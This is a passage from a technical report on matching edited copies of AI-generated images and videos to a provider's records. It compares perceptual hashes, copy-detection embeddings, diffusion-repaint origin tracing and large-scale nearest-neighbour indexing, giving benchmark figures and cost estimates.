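| Adding a 30-pixel black border | 26.6% | 39.5% | 7.6% |
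| Mirroring | 49.0% | 49.8% | 28.2% |
| None (unrelated pictures) | 49.0% | 50.0% | 49.7% |

PDQ's suggested maximum of 30 bits is 11.7% of its length. Compressed and resized copies usually fall well below it, and copies with a small logo added come close to it. The crop changes 83 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 14, so almost none of the cropped copies would match. This crop looks small to a viewer and removes 19% of the picture. The crop in the burning bridge example removes about half as much, but 83 bits is so far above the maximum that PDQ could easily miss that example too.

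PDQ is probably more sensitive to cropping than pHash because its extra bits describe narrower light and dark bands. The slight shift from a small crop makes little difference to a band half the picture wide, but it can move a narrow light band to where a dark one was.

The pHash and PDQ hashes of a mirrored copy differ from the original's almost as much as an unrelated picture's would, even though a person would recognize the copy immediately. In the formula, swapping left and right reverses the sign of F(u, v) whenever u is odd, which is the case for 32 of pHash's 64 waves. Since the median is usually close to zero, most of those 32 bits flip. The provider can easily fix this by also searching for the mirrored version of the picture.

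For their October 2026 benchmark, Kazempourradi and colleagues edited copies of 2,000 images from their archive, which was mostly Amazon product photographs. They used the same 35 kinds of change that they applied to watermarked images, then searched the archive for matches. They set each hash's threshold to allow about one false match per ten million comparisons. PDQ matched 49.5% of the copies, the 256-bit ISCC image hash 45.8%, the 64-bit version 42.7% and pHash 37.3%.

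These averages combine edits that hardly matter with edits that nearly always defeat the hashes:

- **Compression, resizing and changes of color or brightness:** Nearly every hash ranked the original first in almost every case.
- **Heavy crops:** When the copy kept only the central 70% of each side, PDQ never ranked the original first, and ISCC did so for 12% of the copies.
- **Rotation:** PDQ never ranked the original first after a rotation of 15 degrees. Searching for eight mirrored and rotated versions of each copy solved the problem for mirroring and quarter turns, and raised PDQ's overall detection rate to 54.6%.
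- **Borders:** ISCC ranked the original first for every copy with a wide border, because it trims plain borders before hashing. It did worse than PDQ on noisy pictures, with 52% against 100%.
- **Overlays:** No hash ranked the original first when the picture appeared at half size on top of another photograph or inside a screenshot template.

Whether a hash can match the burning bridge screenshot therefore depends partly on what else is on the screen. Any phone buttons or comments around the picture become part of the layout that the hash describes. An investigator can improve the odds of a match by cutting the picture out of the screenshot before searching, though the original 10% crop and the caption would remain.

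Published success rates are hard to compare because studies test different edits. *A-Tag* (2026), a proposal for tagging files cryptographically, reports a much higher rate than the benchmark. Its perceptual hash matched 99.68% of true pairs at the chosen threshold, and 95.2% when images were reduced to half their original size. A provider can learn more from separate results for each type of edit, especially the edits it expects to see.

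Most of these tests used photographs, but *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) used a million AI-generated pictures. Its test edits included a simulated screenshot followed by erased patches or added text. The paper's own neural-network hash was significantly more robust than NeuralHash. Such networks also did better than PDQ on crops and rotations in the October 2026 benchmark.

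### Video hashes

For video, the benchmark tested 120 five-second clips under 24 kinds of change, using an archive of 443 clips. The 256-bit ISCC video hash found 65.2% of the altered copies, TMK+PDQF 63.1% and vPDQ 57.7%. The clips came from only a few films and test sequences, so these figures are less reliable than those for images. Kazempourradi and colleagues aimed for false matches in 1% of searches for clips outside the archive, but the actual rates were 3% to 7%.

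The methods differed most on simulated screen recordings, where TMK+PDQF ranked the original first 99.2% of the time and vPDQ never did. In another test, TMK+PDQF still matched all 30 clips when they played at twice normal speed.

Cropping remained a problem for both. When a crop kept half of the width and half of the height, TMK+PDQF ranked the original first for 1.7% of the clips and vPDQ for none. Even a crop that kept 90% of each side broke a typical match. Since people often crop wide videos to fit an upright phone screen, a provider that relies on these hashes would miss many ordinary copies.

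### Accidental collisions

Two different pictures collide when their perceptual hashes are identical or close enough to fall within the matching threshold. The risk depends on both the algorithm and the pictures. In McKeown and Buchanan's collection, 5,527 photographs shared a single Wavehash value. PDQ never gave the same hash to more than five photographs, and the distances between its hashes of unrelated pictures varied almost exactly as much as they would if the bits were independent and random.

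Simple compositions cause many of the collisions. *MONET* (2026) used pHash to remove duplicates from a large image dataset. It found visually indistinguishable copies at a distance of 2, but even at a distance of 1, some groups contained unrelated pictures with a similar layout. One group showed small objects on plain backgrounds, including a bee, a motocross rider and a coffee mug. A generator that makes many icons or product pictures on white backgrounds would probably produce more of these collisions than one that makes detailed street scenes.

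Adding the same decoration to different pictures also makes their hashes more similar. When McKeown and Buchanan added the same black border to unrelated pictures, the average pHash distance between them fell from 49% to 43%. A logo in the corner lowered it to 47%, and at least one pair of unrelated pictures ended up with identical hashes. The visible watermarks that some generators add could have a similar effect, so a provider should consider hashing pictures without them.

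Perceptual hashes are better at telling apart detailed pictures of the same subject. When Kazempourradi and colleagues searched for 1,000 different photographs of products already in the archive, PDQ matched none of them to the wrong photograph, and ISCC matched about 0.1%. This suggests that PDQ would rarely confuse the picture of the burning bridge with another user's picture of one, unless the two had nearly the same composition.

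Short hashes are a problem when a provider needs very few false matches. At a target of one false match per hundred million comparisons, Kazempourradi and colleagues found no usable threshold for 64-bit pHash or ISCC, because even accepting only identical hashes produced too many false matches. PDQ's longer hashes can distinguish more images, which matters more as the archive grows.

### Deliberate attacks

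People can also attack perceptual hashes, either by changing a picture slightly so that it no longer matches its own record or by altering an unrelated picture so that it matches somebody else's. Researchers have demonstrated both attacks. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that someone who knows the algorithm can often prevent a match with changes that are hard to see. With PDQ and ISCC, forcing a match with a chosen picture was much harder.

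Young and colleagues suggest longer hashes that describe the picture in finer detail, though these need more computing and storage. PDQ's results on crops suggest that finer detail can also make a hash more sensitive to ordinary edits. Defenses for neural-network hashes involve a similar compromise. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) presents a way to make these hashes harder to evade without retraining the network, but some of the protected hashes became worse at recognizing cropped and rotated copies.

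Human review is the main safeguard against accidental and deliberate collisions. C2PA recommends that a person compare the pictures whenever a fingerprint search retrieves a manifest. Young and colleagues consider fingerprints unsuitable for high-confidence public verification but useful to investigators who can examine each match. The reviewer has to see the original, so the provider needs to keep at least a thumbnail of every output. A 10-kilobyte thumbnail is more than 300 times the size of a PDQ hash, and thumbnails for 100 billion outputs would need about a petabyte.

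## Embeddings that recognise an edited copy

A perceptual hash describes where the light and dark areas of a picture lie, so a crop or a collage can prevent a match. An embedding can describe the picture's content in a way that depends much less on position, so it can match many copies that hashes miss. But it may also wrongly match different pictures with similar content, such as two users' pictures of a burning bridge. How often that happens depends largely on how the developers trained the network that produces the embeddings.

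### From a picture to a list of numbers

SSCD is a network that researchers at Meta built to find copied images, and newer methods still measure themselves against it. Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, describe how it turns a picture into an embedding:

1. **Resize the picture** so that its shorter side is 288 pixels.
2. **Run it through a convolutional network.** The output is a coarse grid. At each position in the grid, about 2,000 numbers record how strongly the network responds to different visual patterns there.
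3. **Pool the grid.** For each pattern, the software combines the responses from all positions into one number. It cubes them, takes the average and then takes the cube root, which gives strong responses extra weight.
4. **Reduce the result to 512 numbers**, each a weighted sum of the pooled ones.
5. **Scale the list** so that, as a vector, it has length 1.

Pooling explains much of the advantage that embeddings have over hashes. If a crop moves the burning bridge from the middle of the frame to the left, the network still responds to flames and girders, but at different positions in the grid. The pooled numbers change little, whereas a hash such as PDQ would change a lot.

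### Comparing two embeddings

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For vectors of three numbers,

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (|a| · |b|),

where |a| is the length of the vector, √(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²). Suppose the provider has stored the embedding (2, 1, 2) for the burning bridge picture. All the vectors in this example have length 3.

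| Picture | Embedding | Calculation | Similarity to the stored picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot of the burning bridge | (2, 2, 1) | (4 + 2 + 2)/9 | 0.89 |
| Another user's burning bridge | (1, −2, 2) | (2 − 2 + 4)/9 | 0.44 |
| Lighthouse | (−2, 2, 1) | (−4 + 2 + 2)/9 | 0 |

With a match threshold of 0.75, the system reports the screenshot as a match and rejects the other two. Doubling every number in a vector would not change its similarities, because they depend only on direction. SSCD's embeddings already have length 1, so the software can skip dividing by length.

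### Contrastive training

This kind of training uses unlabelled pictures. The developers take a batch of 4,096 pictures and make two randomly altered versions of each, which gives 8,192 altered pictures. The network computes an embedding for each one. A good network makes each embedding more similar to that of the other version of the same original than to any of the remaining 8,190.

A loss function measures how far the network is from this goal. For one altered picture it is

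loss = −log( e^(s₊/τ) / Σ e^(s/τ) ),

where s₊ is the similarity to the partner, the sum runs over all the other altered pictures including the partner, and τ is a setting called the temperature. Pizzi and colleagues used τ = 0.05. If the three pictures in the table were the only candidates, the fraction inside the logarithm would be about 0.9999 and the loss close to zero. If the other user's bridge had a similarity of 0.85 instead of 0.44, the fraction would fall to 0.69. The training program would then adjust the network to pull the partner closer and push the other bridge away.

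The alterations determine which differences the network learns to ignore. SSCD's included crops, flips, blur, color changes, rotation, JPEG compression, and added text and emoji. Its developers also sometimes blended two pictures or pasted a rectangle from one into another to imitate collages.

Because SSCD learns to ignore added text, it is imprecise on images that consist entirely of text, a weakness Pizzi and colleagues reported. The same weakness could make a provider confuse two generated posters that share a layout but differ in wording. *MONET* reports SSCD similarities of 0.91 and 0.92 between different images made from the same template. SSCD was still useful in that project, removing another 5.22 million images after pHash had removed the duplicates it could find. It caught kinds of copy that pHash tends to miss, such as flips, large crops and pictures with a new background.

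### The same subject or the same picture

*The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) divides image similarity into nested levels: exact duplicates, near-exact duplicates, edited copies of one source image, pictures of the same object, and pictures of the same category of object. A provider tracing an output needs to find matches at the first three levels. Two photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge taken a minute apart belong to the fourth, however similar they look, because neither derives from the other.

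A semantic embedding groups pictures by subject. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. "A bridge on fire at night" is a good caption for thousands of different pictures, so CLIP tends to place them all close together. This is useful for searching a photo library by subject, but a copy-detection embedding should keep those pictures apart and place each one close only to its edited copies.

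The difference matters when many users enter similar prompts. Suppose 5,000 people have asked a generator for a bridge on fire at night. With a semantic embedding, the screenshot might have a similarity of 0.90 to its original and between 0.80 and 0.95 to the other 4,999 pictures, so the original could rank hundreds of places down the list. A threshold of 0.85 would return many false matches, and one of 0.92 would miss the original. With a good copy-detection embedding, the original might still score 0.90 while the other bridges scored 0.50 or less, and a threshold of 0.75 would pick out the right record.

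SSCD's training shows that detecting copies and sorting pictures into categories can conflict. Pizzi and colleagues added a second term to the loss that pushes every embedding away from its nearest neighbor, unless the two come from the same picture. As they gave this term more weight, copy detection improved but classification got worse. Spreading the embeddings evenly separates different pictures of burning bridges, but it also breaks up the cluster of bridge pictures that a classifier needs. Too much weight ruined both, because the embeddings spread out evenly without keeping copies near their originals.

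Even SSCD doesn't separate lookalikes reliably. Its developers acknowledge that it may report different photographs of one landmark as copies.

### The DISC21 test

Most research on copy detection since 2021 has used DISC21, a dataset that Douze and colleagues built for a public competition. It has an archive of 1 million unedited images and two sets of 50,000 queries, one for development and one for the final test. In each set, 10,000 queries are edited copies of archive images. The other 40,000 are distractors, which are edited images whose originals are not in the archive. They are included because most images that a real system checks will not match anything.

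Software made about 60% of the edits, and 11 people using the image editor GIMP made the rest. The edits are harsher than those on an ordinary social network. The software usually applied several in a row, including crops, filters, pasting the picture onto another one, and placing it inside the interface of a social media app, like the burning bridge screenshot.

The two measures used to summarize the results are based on precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported matches that are correct, and recall is the share of true copies that the system finds. Douze and colleagues give an example in which a system finds 6,000 of the 10,000 copies and reports 1,500 false matches. Its recall is 60% and its precision is 6,000/7,500, or 80%.

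**Recall at 90% precision** is the share of copies that a system finds when its threshold is set so that at least 90% of the matches it reports are correct.

**Micro average precision** measures performance across all match thresholds. The evaluator puts the reported matches for all queries into one list, sorted from highest to lowest similarity. At each correct match, they calculate the precision of the list down to that point, then add up these values and divide by the total number of true copies. If there are three copies to find and the list reads correct, wrong, correct, correct, the precision values are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, so the score is 0.81. Using one list for all queries favours systems whose similarity scores are comparable across pictures, which a single match threshold requires.

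Neither score carries over directly to a larger archive. In the example with 1,500 false matches, an archive ten times as large would produce about 15,000 at the same threshold, and precision would fall from 80% to 29%. With 100 billion outputs, there would be 150 million false matches and precision would be 0.004%. A provider would therefore have to set a much stricter threshold, which would miss more copies.

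### What SSCD and the competition achieved

On the development queries, SSCD reached a micro average precision of 61.5%, compared with 13.1% for SimCLR, the general-purpose contrastive method that Pizzi and colleagues started from.

A correction called score normalization raised SSCD's result to 72.5%. Some pictures, such as a plain blue sky, resemble so many others that a high similarity score is weak evidence of a copy. The correction takes a picture's average similarity to its nearest neighbors in a separate background collection, multiplies it by a weight, and subtracts the result from the match's score. With a weight of 1, a match at 0.80 for the sky would fall to 0.05 if its nearest neighbors averaged 0.75, while a match at 0.70 for an unusual picture would fall only to 0.40 if its neighbors averaged 0.30. Pizzi and colleagues warn that this may make it harder to detect copies of pictures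 that resemble the background collection. For example, a provider whose background collection contained many pictures of burning bridges could have trouble detecting copies of another burning-bridge picture.

The 2021 Image Similarity Challenge drew more than 200 participants. Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues (2022), in *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge*, analyzed the leading entries and found that severe crops and pasting onto an unrelated image were the hardest edits. Combining edits reduced performance by more than the sum of their separate effects, because each further edit caused a larger drop than the one before.

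The best systems nevertheless matched many images after edits that make perceptual hashes fail. VisionForce, which won the track that allowed any method, found the original about half the time when cropping left only 6–12% of the picture. When the picture covered less than a fifth of a composite, it found the original about 80% of the time.

The final queries also included images that the organizers had altered to fool a neural network. These reduced matching accuracy less than crops and overlays did. Such an attack works well only against the network it was designed for, and many teams combined several networks. A provider that publishes its exact network would lose some of this protection.

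### Comparing two pictures directly

VisionForce owed part of its success to a second step that used a matcher, a network that takes two pictures together and estimates whether one is a copy of the other. An embedding has to summarize a whole picture before anyone knows what it will be compared with. If the burning bridge fills a small corner of a collage, most of the collage's embedding describes the other pictures. A matcher can compare the bridge with that corner alone, but it is far too slow to run against a whole archive. A provider would use embeddings to find a short list of candidates and run the matcher only on those, and would need copies of the original pictures to do so.

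Lu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection*, improved both kinds of network by giving them more detailed feedback in training. In ordinary contrastive training, the only feedback is whether two pictures match. Their software also tracks where every pixel goes as it edits a training picture. It might record that 48% of one small square in the edited copy came from one square of the original and the rest from three neighboring squares. They then train the network to match the squares in those proportions. On the development queries, this raised the matcher's micro average precision from 70.9% to 83.5%, but the embedding's only from 68.9% to 70.5%.

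The table compares their networks with entries from 2021 on the harder final queries.

| Method | Micro average precision | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, best published entry of 2021 | 63.5% | 55.4% |
| Embedding, Lu and colleagues | 65.8% | 61.0% |
| Matcher, winner in 2021 | 83.3% | 73.1% |
| Matcher, runner-up in 2021 | 82.9% | 79.2% |
| Matcher, Lu and colleagues | 85.6% | 80.0% |

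Progress on this test has been modest in more than four years, and is partly in efficiency. On the development queries, Lu and colleagues used one small network to slightly outscore an earlier competition system that combined 33. For a provider, the difference between embeddings and matchers matters more than the improvement from 2021 to 2026. At 90% precision, even the newest embedding misses 39% of these heavily edited copies, while the matcher misses 20%.

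### Lookalikes

DISC21 is a poor guide to how well embeddings would distinguish between 5,000 similar images of burning bridges, because its creators removed the most obvious pairs of lookalikes from the archive. They did so because they couldn't always tell such pairs from edited copies. Some lookalikes remained and still caused errors. Papakipos and colleagues found that false matches often showed the same object or face from a slightly different viewpoint.

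Scores fall sharply on NDEC, a dataset that deliberately adds lookalikes to DISC21. According to *Relational Self-supervised Distillation with Compact Descriptors for Image Copy Detection* (2024), SSCD's micro average precision is only 23.3% on NDEC even with score normalization, compared with 72.5% on DISC21. Lu and colleagues' matcher did much better on NDEC, reaching 72.5%. But at 90% precision, where one in ten reported matches is false, it found only 36.8% of the true copies, compared with the 78.2% they obtained on DISC21's final queries without extra tuning.

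The lookalikes in NDEC are photographs. Generated images could be easier to separate, because two users' pictures of a burning bridge may differ in every detail, or harder, because one user may request the same scene repeatedly with small changes to the prompt. A provider can test this on its own archive by taking groups of outputs with nearly identical prompts, editing some of them, and counting how often the search returns the wrong member of the group. Randomly chosen pairs are easier to tell apart, so a threshold set with them would look safer than it is.

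### Pictures repainted by another model

All the edits so far keep at least some of the original pixels, although they may move, blur or recolor them. But someone could also give the burning bridge picture to another company's model and ask for the same scene in winter. The model then generates a new picture with a similar layout, which may not share any pixels with the original. An investigator may want to find the original whether or not the new picture counts as the same output.

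Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step. A common way to repaint a picture with one is as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers.
2. The software adds random noise to the grid. More noise leaves less of the original.
3. The diffusion model estimates the noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt.
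4. A decoder turns the cleaned grid back into a picture.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Origin Identification for Text-Guided Image-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built a dataset, OriPID, to test whether a search can find the original of a picture that a diffusion model has repainted. For training, they took 100,000 images, had GPT-4o write 20 prompts for each, and used Stable Diffusion 2 to make 2 million repainted pictures, one per prompt. For testing, they repainted 5,000 other images with each of seven models, including Stable Diffusion 2, and searched for the originals in an archive of 1 million images from DISC21.

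The evaluation used mean average precision, which averages the scores of individual queries. When a query has only one original, its score is 1 divided by the original's place in the results, so second place gives 0.5. Almost all existing embeddings performed poorly. Averaged over the seven models, CLIP scored 2.9% and SSCD 14.8%. The best, a copy-detection network designed to cope with unfamiliar edits, scored 29.1%.

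Training a search network on repainted pictures helped it recognise edited copies, but mostly those repainted by the same diffusion model. Each diffusion model has its own visual style, and a network trained on one style does not work well on another. A simple classifier was 95.9% accurate at identifying which of the seven models had made a picture. The dependence on style is a serious weakness because a provider can't know which model someone will use.

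The solution that Wang and colleagues propose starts from the encoder in step 1. They show that the encoder's output for the repainted picture, E(g), and for the original, E(o), are related by

E(g) − E(o) = √((1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ) · (ε − ε̂).

Here ε is the noise that the software added, ε̂ is the model's estimate of it, and ᾱ is the share of the original signal's variance that remains. If the estimate is good, the difference is small. The method then multiplies each encoding by a matrix of weights trained to bring repainted pictures even closer to their originals. The training also pushes unrelated pictures apart, because otherwise a matrix of zeros would meet the goal by making all encodings identical.

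| Method | Stable Diffusion 2, used in training | Six other models |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on repainted pictures | 87.1% | 52.2% |
| Encoder alone | 51.0% | 46.9% |
| Encoder with learned matrix | 88.8% | 86.6% |

For the six models not used in training, the original came first in 84.5% of searches. The method also tolerated ordinary damage after the edit. Strong JPEG compression lowered mean average precision on these models by 0.3 percentage points, and strong blur lowered it by 3.7.

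Wang and colleagues call the method theoretically guaranteed, which is too strong for practical purposes. They assume that the model estimates the noise well. Heavy repainting is harder because their formula multiplies the error by a factor that grows as less of the signal remains. The factor is 1 when half of the signal remains and about 10 when 1% remains, so the same error moves the new picture about ten times as far from the original. Their argument that one matrix works for other models also relies on a pattern they observed in experiments. They note that some editing methods, such as InstructPix2Pix, work differently and fall outside the theory.

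Every query in the test had an original in the archive, so the 84.5% does not measure how the method handles a picture that came from somewhere else. DISC21 includes 40,000 distractors per set to cover this case. A provider that adopted the method would need to run a similar test before setting a threshold. It would also have to store a second embedding for every output.

The training method of Lu and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because it requires a map from each pixel of the copy to its source, which doesn't exist for a repainted picture.

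Once a search has produced a candidate, *EditTrack* (2025) could check it. It takes a base image and a suspicious one and tests whether an AI editing model made the second from the first. It re-edits images to capture the traces that editing leaves, and can also attribute the edit to a particular model. For the winter bridge, it could help distinguish a repainted copy from a picture that somebody else generated independently. It needs both pictures, so it can't find the original in an archive.

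### Searches that only guess whether a picture is AI-made

Some AI detectors use embeddings to find similar pictures in a collection, then use those examples to classify an image as AI-generated or not, but they don't trace the image.

One of them, *RAVID* (Keita, Bougueffa Eutamene and colleagues, 2025), uses a database of pictures labelled as real or generated. It retrieves the pictures most similar to the one in question and passes them, with their labels, to a model that can interpret images and text, which then classifies the picture as real or AI-generated. RAVID was right 93.85% of the time on average in a test with 19 generators, and 80.27% after blurring or JPEG compression. For the burning bridge, it might retrieve several generated pictures of fires and correctly classify this one as AI-generated too, even if none of them is its original.

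EmbedAIDetect keeps one collection of AI-generated images and one of human-made images, and assigns a new picture to whichever collection contains its nearest neighbor. Sharma, Carvalho and Bhunia (2025), in *Provenance of AI-Generated Images*, tested it with 9,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 6,074 works of human art. With CLIP embeddings, it was right 99.51% of the time. It would probably be less accurate elsewhere. All the AI pictures came from one generator, with prompts for things like a neon concert hall in low-poly style, so subject and style alone may have separated many of them from the human art.

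The system also stores a hash of each embedding on a blockchain, so nobody can secretly change the collection. But any edit that changes the embedding also changes its hash, so the blockchain can confirm only exact matches, as with an ordinary file hash.

Sharma and colleagues ran one test that resembles tracing. They edited each of the 9,000 generated pictures and checked whether the edited copy's nearest neighbor in the collection was its original. After they covered parts of each picture with three to five white patches, CLIP found the right original for 73.34%, the lowest score of the five networks, though it had been the best of them at separating AI pictures from human art. DINOv2, a general-purpose network trained without captions, scored 99.62%. That result doesn't make DINOv2 a safe choice for tracing, because an archive of 9,000 pictures is tiny and the network scored only 4.3%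 on the repainted pictures of Wang and colleagues.

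## Searching an archive of billions of outputs

A network that finds the right picture among 9,000 may fail among ten billion, because a larger archive contains more lookalikes. A provider with a large archive therefore needs a stricter match threshold. Comparing a screenshot with every stored embedding also takes longer as the archive grows, so the provider usually needs an index, a data structure that lets the software skip most of the comparisons. Both the stricter threshold and the index make the search miss some copies.

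### The steps of a search

For the burning bridge screenshot, a search would go as follows.

1. **Compute the embedding.** The provider runs the screenshot through the same network that it used for the archive and gets a list of, say, 512 numbers.
2. **Find candidates.** An approximate nearest-neighbor index returns a few hundred stored embeddings that are probably the closest. It is approximate because it can overlook some.
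3. **Compare the candidates closely.** Slower software, such as a matcher network, compares the screenshot with each candidate picture.
4. **Report a match or none.** If the best candidate passes the match threshold, the system returns its generation record. Otherwise it reports that it found nothing.

Content moderation systems already work much like this. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's open-source software for such searches and lists moderation among its main uses. Moderators label pictures and videos that break the rules, and a network such as SSCD turns them into embeddings. The system then looks for stored examples within a set distance of each new upload and passes any matches to further classifiers or human reviewers.

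### Storage and exhaustive search

At two bytes per number, an embedding of 512 numbers takes 1,024 bytes, so ten billion embeddings take about 10 terabytes. Comparing the screenshot with all of them requires about 5 trillion multiplications. Reading the data probably takes longer than multiplying. A server that reads 200 gigabytes a second from memory would need about 50 seconds, and one that reads from disk would need much longer.

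This exhaustive search always finds the most similar embedding. It takes 50 seconds, which is acceptable for an investigator with a single picture but far too slow for a provider that wants to check every new picture on a social network. The provider can save some work by checking many pictures in one pass over the data, but it will probably want an index as well.

### Searching only part of the archive

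The inverted file is a common index for very large collections. To build one, the software groups similar stored embeddings into clusters, saves each cluster as a separate list, and computes the cluster's average, called its centroid. To search, it compares the screenshot's embedding with all the centroids and looks only through the lists of the closest few.

With N embeddings, K clusters of equal size and P lists searched, the number of comparisons is

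K + P · N/K.

For ten billion embeddings, a million clusters and 100 lists, this gives 1 million comparisons with centroids and 1 million with stored embeddings, which together equal one five-thousandth of the archive's size. The total is smallest when K = √(PN), which gives the million clusters used here. Real clusters vary in size, which raises the number of comparisons somewhat.

The search misses the original when it skips the list that contains it. Suppose the embedding of the burning bridge picture lies near the edge of its cluster. The crop and the caption shift the screenshot's embedding slightly, so the original's cluster may no longer be among the 100 closest. If it isn't, the software never compares the two images, however similar they are.

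Searching more lists reduces such misses but takes longer. Douze and colleagues timed searches of up to a billion embeddings and fitted a formula to the results. According to that formula, an archive ten times as large takes about 2.2 times as long to search if the index must find the true nearest neighbor 90% of the time, and 2.8 times as long if it must do so 99% of the time.

A graph index links each embedding to some of its neighbors, and a search follows these links toward the query. Graph indexes suit smaller collections, but they take a lot of memory and time to build. Douze and colleagues consider inverted files the only option once the embeddings must be compressed to fit in memory. Their software can delete entries from an inverted file but not from its graph indexes, which matters if users can delete their pictures.

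### Compressing the embeddings

Product quantization can shrink each embedding from 1,024 bytes to 64:

1. The software cuts the 512 numbers into 64 pieces of 8 numbers each.
2. For each of the 64 positions, it learns 256 typical pieces from a sample of the archive.
3. It replaces each piece with the number of the most similar typical piece. A number from 0 to 255 fits into one byte.

Ten billion compressed embeddings take 640 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one large server. They are also quick to compare. Once per query, the software computes the distance from each of the query's 64 pieces to the 256 typical pieces, which takes 64 × 256 = 16,384 small calculations. Each comparison then needs only 64 lookups in the table of those distances and some addition.

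The compressed embedding is an approximation, so the original may rank lower in the list of candidates or be missing from it. The loss of accuracy depends on the data. *Toward a Scientific Discovery Engine for Weather and Climate Data* (2026) combined an inverted file with product quantization for up to 23.55 million embeddings, and the index returned more than 92% of the true ten nearest neighbors. But in *Towards Enabling Distance-Based Memory Addressing* (2026), the recall of this kind of index leveled off much lower at a billion embeddings than at a million, because the typical pieces described the larger collection less accurately.

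Kazempourradi and colleagues tested a more drastic kind of compression, turning DINOv2 embeddings of 1,536 bytes into strings of 256 bits (32 bytes). The share of edited copies they detected fell from 61.2% to 51.9%.

A provider can recover some of the accuracy by keeping the full embeddings on disk and using them to re-rank a shortlist. Re-ranking 1,000 candidates requires reading about a megabyte, but it can't recover an original that isn't on the shortlist. Other systems keep most of the index on disk. *LAANN* (2026) tests such systems on a billion embeddings, with enough memory for 30% of the data, and finds that searches at that scale follow longer paths and need more disk reads.

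Engineers have indexed collections far larger than ten billion or even 100 billion items. Douze and colleagues describe an index of 1.5 trillion embeddings, each compressed to 54 bytes. A few hundred servers built the index, which takes up 83 tebibytes (about 91 terabytes). A search takes roughly a second when split across 20 machines.

### Queries that the index fails

An index that finds most true matches on average can still fail badly on some images. In *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, Loh and Lee (2026) tuned common indexes until they returned 99% of the true nearest neighbors on average. The average held on new queries of the same kind, but the indexes missed at least one of the ten nearest neighbors for 5.8–7.3% of queries. They also cite a test of another index that returned 90% of the true neighbors on average but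 none for 4.8% of queries.

They mention copy detection as a case where this matters, because a copy the search misses stays in circulation. Their figures are probably too pessimistic for tracing, at least when copies are lightly edited. The provider needs only one neighbor, the original, and it is usually much closer to the query than the tenth neighbor is.

Results got far worse when the queries were of a different kind from those used for tuning, such as sentences sent to an index of pictures. The search missed one of the ten nearest neighbors for between 19.9% and 98.4% of these queries. Tuning with real queries brought the failure rate back to its ordinary level in most of the cases Loh and Lee tried. A provider should tune its index with edited copies, even though an edited copy differs from an unedited output much less than a sentence does from a picture.

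An archive also changes as users make and delete pictures. Loh and Lee tuned an inverted file once and then replaced a tenth of its contents five times, and the share of queries that fell short of 99% recall rose from 13.5% to 22.3%. Their method, PQR-Search, keeps the chance of falling short below a chosen limit for every query, even after these changes. It takes about 2.5 times as long per query as a popular graph index.

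### Comparing the candidates

Lu and colleagues searched DISC21's archive of a million pictures for the originals of edited copies. Their embedding put the original among 400 candidates for 94.3% of the copies, and their matcher then kept it in the top 10 for 93.4% of all the copies, so most of the misses came from the embedding.

Those 400 candidates are 0.04% of the archive. The same share of an archive of ten billion similar pictures would be 4 million. If the matcher took 5 milliseconds per pair, it could check 400 candidates in two seconds, but 4 million would take more than five hours. A large provider therefore has to keep the list short, and will miss heavily edited copies whose originals rank too low to be included.

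A perceptual hash takes little compute as an extra check, but it doesn't always help. In *MONET*, SSCD incorrectly matched some images that shared a template as copies. pHash distinguished two bar charts, whose hashes differed by 20 bits, but not two pictures with the same portrait and different quotations. The check would also reject many genuine copies that had been heavily cropped.

### False matches in a large archive

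If unrelated pictures have a one in a hundred million chance (10⁻⁸) of passing the match threshold, a search of ten billion pictures produces on average

10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 false matches.

The index reduces the search to 2 million comparisons, but it doesn't solve this problem because it skips only the least similar pictures, which would not have matched anyway. The lookalikes tend to be in the lists it searches.

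Raising the threshold removes false matches but also rejects copies. The figures below are invented to show the pattern.

| Match threshold | False-match chance per comparison | Average false matches per search | Edited copies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10⁻⁸ | 100 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 10⁻⁹ | 10 | 70% |
| 0.80 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 63% |
| 0.85 | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.90 | 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 40% |

An investigator with one screenshot could use a threshold of 0.80 and compare one or two candidates by eye. But suppose the provider scans a million pictures a day, 10,000 of which it made. Even at a threshold of 0.90, the search would find 4,000 of those 10,000 and report 10,000 false matches, so 71% of the reported matches would be wrong. Automatic scanning needs either a threshold above 0.90 or a good matcher to check the results.

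Published tests don't measure false-match rates as low as such an archive needs. At a false-match chance of 10⁻⁷ per comparison, Kazempourradi and colleagues detected 71.2% of edited copies with SSCD and 75.5% with the winning embedding from the 2021 competition. In an archive of ten billion, each search would return about 1,000 false matches at that rate. A provider can measure much lower rates on its own archive, because searching it for 10,000 unrelated pictures gives 10¹⁴ comparisons. Douze and colleagues, who created DISC21, note that large-scale copy detection mostly runs at high precision and low recall, which means that operators accept many missed copies to keep false matches rare.

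### Clips inside longer videos

The usual way to index a video is to sample one frame per second and compute an embedding for each, so the embeddings for a billion ten-second clips need as much storage as those for ten billion pictures. A single embedding for the whole video would need less storage, but it works poorly when someone puts a short clip into a longer video, because the rest of the footage dominates the embedding.

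Suppose someone inserts a four-second clip of the burning bridge into a compilation of news footage. The software compares every sampled frame of the compilation with every sampled frame of the clip:

| Second of the compilation | Clip, second 1 | Clip, second 2 | Clip, second 3 | Clip, second 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 21 | **0.9** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 22 | 0.6 | **0.9** | 0.6 | 0.4 |
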